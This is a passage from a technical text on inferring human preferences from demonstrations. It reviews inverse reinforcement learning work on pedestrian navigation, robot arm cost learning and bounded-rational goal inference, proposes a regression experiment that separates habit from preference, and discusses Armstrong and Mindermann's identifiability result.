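Researchers in robot navigation already use this factorization, though not to model hysteresis. In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues model how pedestrians get past obstacles and each other. They assign a probability to each homotopy class and use a maximum entropy distribution over smooth trajectories within each class. The weights on movement features, such as acceleration and clearance, are the same in every class. The choice of class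 has separate weights on features such as which side two people pass each other on and whether someone walks through a group.

One feature of a class is the cost of its best trajectory. If $\kappa$ is the weight on this feature, the log odds of passing the bar on the right are $-0.4\,\kappa a$. With $\kappa = 1$ this is the maximum entropy model, and with $\kappa = 0$ the choice of side does not depend on the cost. Twenty reaches on the right would make the estimate of $\kappa$ negative, as if the person preferred the higher-cost side. This is wrong, but the error affects only the first factor, and the scatter still gives $a = 10$.

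The separation also makes sampling easier. Kretzschmar and colleagues start a sampler at the best trajectory of each class, so it never has to cross from one side of an obstacle to the other. An earlier method of theirs represented each class by its best trajectory alone, and it predicted very unlikely classes too often. The bar example shows why, if we suppose that a demonstrator follows the maximum entropy model with $a = 10$. The average of length plus $y^2/2$ over their reaches is 1.057, raised mostly by scatter. A model without scatter can match that average only by taking the long side more often, so fitting it gives $a \approx 4.5$, and it predicts the long side 14% of the time instead of 1.8%.

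The tests of the factorized model used an hour of recordings of four people walking between numbered stations and 12 minutes of recordings of pedestrians at a hotel entrance. In cross-validation, the model predicted positions more accurately than three other methods. Ten people also watched animations and judged whether each showed real pedestrians. They accepted as real 79% of the real recordings, 68% of the model's trajectories and 40% of those from the earlier method.

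These tests measure how well the model imitates people, but they don't show why anyone chose a side. The side features omit previous choices, so a walker's habit would look like a preference for the left or the right. A feature for previous choices could be added without changing the rest of the framework.

### A coarse graph and a local optimizer

Byravan and colleagues also treat the route and the details of the movement differently, but they use one cost function for both. They noticed that people often dislike planned robot movements because of their coarse shape, such as the direction of approach, while existing planners handle smoothness well. They therefore learn the cost function on a coarse graph and leave the smoothing to a local optimizer.

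The graph consists of 210,000 arm positions sampled around 21 points on the straight line from the start to the goal in the space of joint angles. The samples are more widely spread near the middle of the line, and each is connected to its 15 nearest neighbours. The graph doesn't depend on the demonstrations, so a robot can build one in a new scene. Each demonstration is matched to the graph path that follows it most closely, and the weights of about 100 features are fitted by maximum entropy, with $Z$ summed over paths in the graph. The optimizer then smooths low-cost or sampled graph paths under the learned cost, and the robot executes the result with the lowest cost.

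The tests used two robot arms with seven joints each. There were three tasks: approaching an object from a given side, carrying a can upright, and carrying a cup upright without passing over electronic devices. Four users guided the arm by hand, giving about 50 demonstrations per task, with 70% used for learning and the rest for testing.

| Source of the movement | Wrong side of the object | Tilt of the can | Tilt of the cup | Above electronics |
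|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 9.4° | 7.4° | 2.1% |
| Planner that only avoids obstacles | 57% | 13.0° | 18.2° | 17.3% |
| Cheapest graph path, not smoothed | 45% | 10.8° | 9.9° | 11.1% |
| Optimizer, from cheapest graph path | 29% | 8.8° | 5.4° | 4.3% |
| Optimizer, from random paths | 27% | 8.9° | 5.5° | 3.1% |
| Optimizer, from sampled graph paths | 25% | 8.6° | 5.3° | 1.2% |

The percentages are shares of the points along each movement. In the approach task, the hand started on the wrong side, so a score of zero was impossible. The full method held the can and the cup straighter than people did. Its advantage over people in avoiding electronics is within the standard errors. Random starting paths did almost as well as paths from the graph, which suggests that the graph mattered more for learning the cost than for finding routes afterwards.

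Byravan and colleagues also tried to learn without the graph. They ran the local optimizer under the current cost, compared the features of its output with those of the demonstrations, and adjusted the weights. This failed to converge whether the optimizer started from a straight path or from many random ones, and even when learning began with the cost already learned on the graph. They concluded that purely local methods could not learn such costs and expected similar trouble with Levine and Koltun's method.

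That expectation is untested, and the baseline is weak evidence about it. An optimizer's output can lie in a different basin from the demonstration and can jump to another basin when the weights change slightly, so the features of the output and the demonstration may never match. Levine and Koltun's likelihood avoids this problem because it uses only the slope and curvature at the demonstration. However, it would have needed smooth versions of the binary features used here, which have no slope except where they switch.

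The graph does not help when the demonstrator is stuck in a local optimum. The coarse stage still assumes that the person compared both sides of the bar, so it would infer that they dislike the cup, and the optimizer would then smooth a path that avoids it. In the experiment, the users had a description of the task, so when they steered round a laptop they probably meant to.

### Planners that stop searching early

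The first factor can also come from a model of how the demonstrator plans. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who searches for a plan, stops after exploring a random number of states, and carries out the most promising partial plan found. The person searches again only when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Because the randomness is in the planning, a single bad plan can account for a long series of bad actions.

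In one test, a simulated person in a maze used up a key on the nearest door and could no longer reach the gem they wanted. An observer using this planning model still identified the gem. In a small pilot study, eight people judged the goals in ten such recordings, and their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the model's and at 0.51 with those of an observer that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Many of the larger accuracy tests used behaviour simulated from the same planning model, which favours that model. When tested on recordings of five real people, it still ranked the correct goal first three quarters of the way through in 79% of cases in the maze and 73% in a task with lettered blocks.

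Suppose that at the bar, a short search by a person who doesn't mind the cup finds only the right side one time in five. If the person searches afresh before every reach, ten reaches on the right are as improbable as ten independent errors, so limited search alone doesn't explain the repetition. But if they keep a plan that works, the whole series has a probability of one in five. Someone who strongly dislikes the cup is then only about five times as likely as this person to produce the data, whether there are ten reaches or a thousand. In the globally normalized model, the factor was $5 \times 10^{34}$ for 20 reaches.

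Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let plans persist within one task but not from one attempt to the next, so an observer would have to add persistence across attempts. They restrict the model to finite sets of goals and discrete actions, and suggest motion planners as a possible extension. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) extends this line of work to open-ended goals and uses a deterministic planner with a fixed limit on its computation. Such a planner repeats itself even without memory, because the same search from the same start gives the same plan, so it may miss the left side every time.

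If a person improves a movement step by step, their starting guess decides which side they end up on, just as it decides which local optimum the solver finds in *Diversity in Action*. Starting from the straight path to the target would probably lead them to the left, while starting from their last reach keeps them on the right.

A person might copy the last side with a fixed probability and otherwise compare the sides afresh. In Warburton's random block, the previous side changed the log odds by 1.51. With the obstacle at the centre, copying 36% of the time would produce that change. Where a fresh comparison would favour the left by 20 to 1, the copying model predicts a change of about 3.0, whereas a bias that adds to the log odds predicts 1.5 everywhere. Warburton and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on the obstacle's position, but they tested for a steady change from left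 to right, which could miss copying because copying strengthens the effect equally on both sides of the centre. Their additive model reproduced the observed choices, so an additive bias is a reasonable starting point.

### An experiment that separates bias from preference

To find out why someone goes right, the observer has to vary the possible reasons independently. A logistic regression can then estimate the weight of each:

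$$\log \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{left})} = \beta_0 - \beta_D D + \beta_C C + \beta_H H .$$

Here $D$ is the extra length of the right side. $C$ is 1 when the cup is beside the left end, −1 when it is beside the right end and 0 when there is no cup. $H$ is 1 after a run of reaches on the right and −1 after a run on the left. The constant $\beta_0$ covers a fixed dislike of the left, such as one caused by a sore shoulder. In the original recordings $D = 0.4$, $C = 1$ and $H = 1$ on every reach, so the regression can estimate only one combination of the four coefficients.

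The table gives the probability of going right under four explanations, each with $\beta_D = 10$ and a strength of 8. The person has already seen both sides, so no explanation assumes they are uninformed. With the wait, the history effect shrinks in the same proportion as in Warburton's forced-wait experiment, and the person who searches too little finds the left side.

| Reason for going right | As recorded | Cup moved to the right end | After five forced reaches on the left | After a long wait |
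|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the previous side ($\beta_H = 8$) | 98% | 98% | below 0.1% | 32% |
| Dislikes the cup ($\beta_C = 8$) | 98% | below 0.1% | 98% | 98% |
| Dislikes the left ($\beta_0 = 8$) | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Searches too little each time | 98% | 98% | 98% | 2% |

All four people behave alike in the original recordings, but no two rows are identical. The cup has to move independently of the bar, because if it always stands at the left end, disliking the cup looks the same as disliking the left.

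Sliding the bar away and back, as in the test for a sore shoulder, also separates a habit from a dislike of the cup. On the outward sweep, both people change to the left when the right side is about 0.8 longer, so that sweep alone can't distinguish them. By then the bar has moved 0.23 to the right and no longer blocks the straight path. On the way back, the person who dislikes the cup changes sides when the bar is at about the same position, but the person with the habit changes only when the left side is about 0.8 longer.

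One forced reach may not undo the effect of a long history. At the learning rate of 0.32 from Warburton's fitted model, one forced reach on the left after a long run on the right lowers $H$ from 1 to 0.36, two lower it to −0.08, and five to −0.71. After one forced reach, the stuck demonstrator would go right 25% of the time at the original bar and 71% of the time with half the detour. In the second case, the observer could mistake this person for someone who dislikes the cup.

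The fitted model also predicts how much one previous trial matters when the order is random. The predicted difference between having gone right and having gone left is $2 \times 0.32 \times 2.69 \approx 1.72$ in log odds. The measured difference is 1.51, with a 95% interval of 1.19 to 1.83, so the weight the model gives to long runs agrees with the effect of a single trial.

Forcing the previous reach, rather than just recording it, also keeps differences between people from looking like hysteresis. Suppose half of a group dislikes the cup and goes right 98.2% of the time, while the other half goes left just as often, and nobody has any hysteresis. In the pooled data, the log odds of a reach on the right are 6.6 higher after a reach on the right than after one on the left, only because the previous reach indicates which half the person belongs to. Warburton and colleagues addressed this problem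 by giving each participant a separate constant in the regression. An observer can remove it by choosing the previous side with a coin toss.

Most of the free reaches should be made where the person might go either way. At the original bar, where all four people go right 98% of the time, a reach provides about 7% as much information about the coefficients as one at even odds. With 100 reaches at even odds in a balanced design, each two-way effect, coded as 1 and −1, has a standard error of about 0.2. With the same coding, the effect of a single previous trial in Warburton's data is about 0.75, so 100 reaches from one person could be enough to detect it.

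The ratio $\beta_C/\beta_D$ corresponds to $w/a$, the detour the person would accept to avoid the cup. The maximum entropy model requires $\beta_D$ and $a$ to be equal, so comparing $\beta_D$ with the $a$ estimated from the scatter tests the model.

### What the design has to assume

If the regression gives a large $\beta_H$ and a $\beta_C$ of zero, the observer concludes that the person is stuck and does not mind the cup. A sceptic can reply that the same choices fit someone who repeats movements on purpose because they enjoy it.

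Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this kind of reply is always available. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and their setup can include the person's history, so the result would still hold for a larger experiment at the bar.

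Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. The explanation that a person wants nothing and just happens to act this way is about as simple as any can be, and so is the explanation that their only wish at each moment is to do exactly what they do. Every sensible account of what the person wants and how they choose also has a reversed version of similar complexity, in which they love long paths and always choose what they like least. These results measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, and they assume a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that sensible explanations are more complex than the empty ones.

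The experiment at the bar gets an answer because it adds four assumptions:

1. People try to lower their cost, so someone who usually takes the shorter path prefers short paths.
2. Length, the cup and any fixed dislike of the left belong to the cost, while the previous side belongs to the way the person chooses.
3. The weights in the cost stay the same when the bar moves, when the observer forces a reach, and when the person has to wait.
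4. The regression includes everything that matters, and the effects add up in the log odds.

Data can show that the last two assumptions are wrong. For example, if the cup matters more after a wait, adding an interaction term between the cup and the wait will reveal it. No choice the person makes can contradict the first two, because a different planner would explain that choice equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. They hope that a few minimal normative assumptions, with enough data, will determine the rest.

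The forced wait weakened the influence of previous successes, whereas a real fondness for repetition would probably persist after a second and a half of thought. This gives some reason to treat history as part of the choice rather than part of the cost. The observer could also ask which side the person would rather have taken. This assumes that people report their preferences correctly, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such reports can change with the order of the questions.
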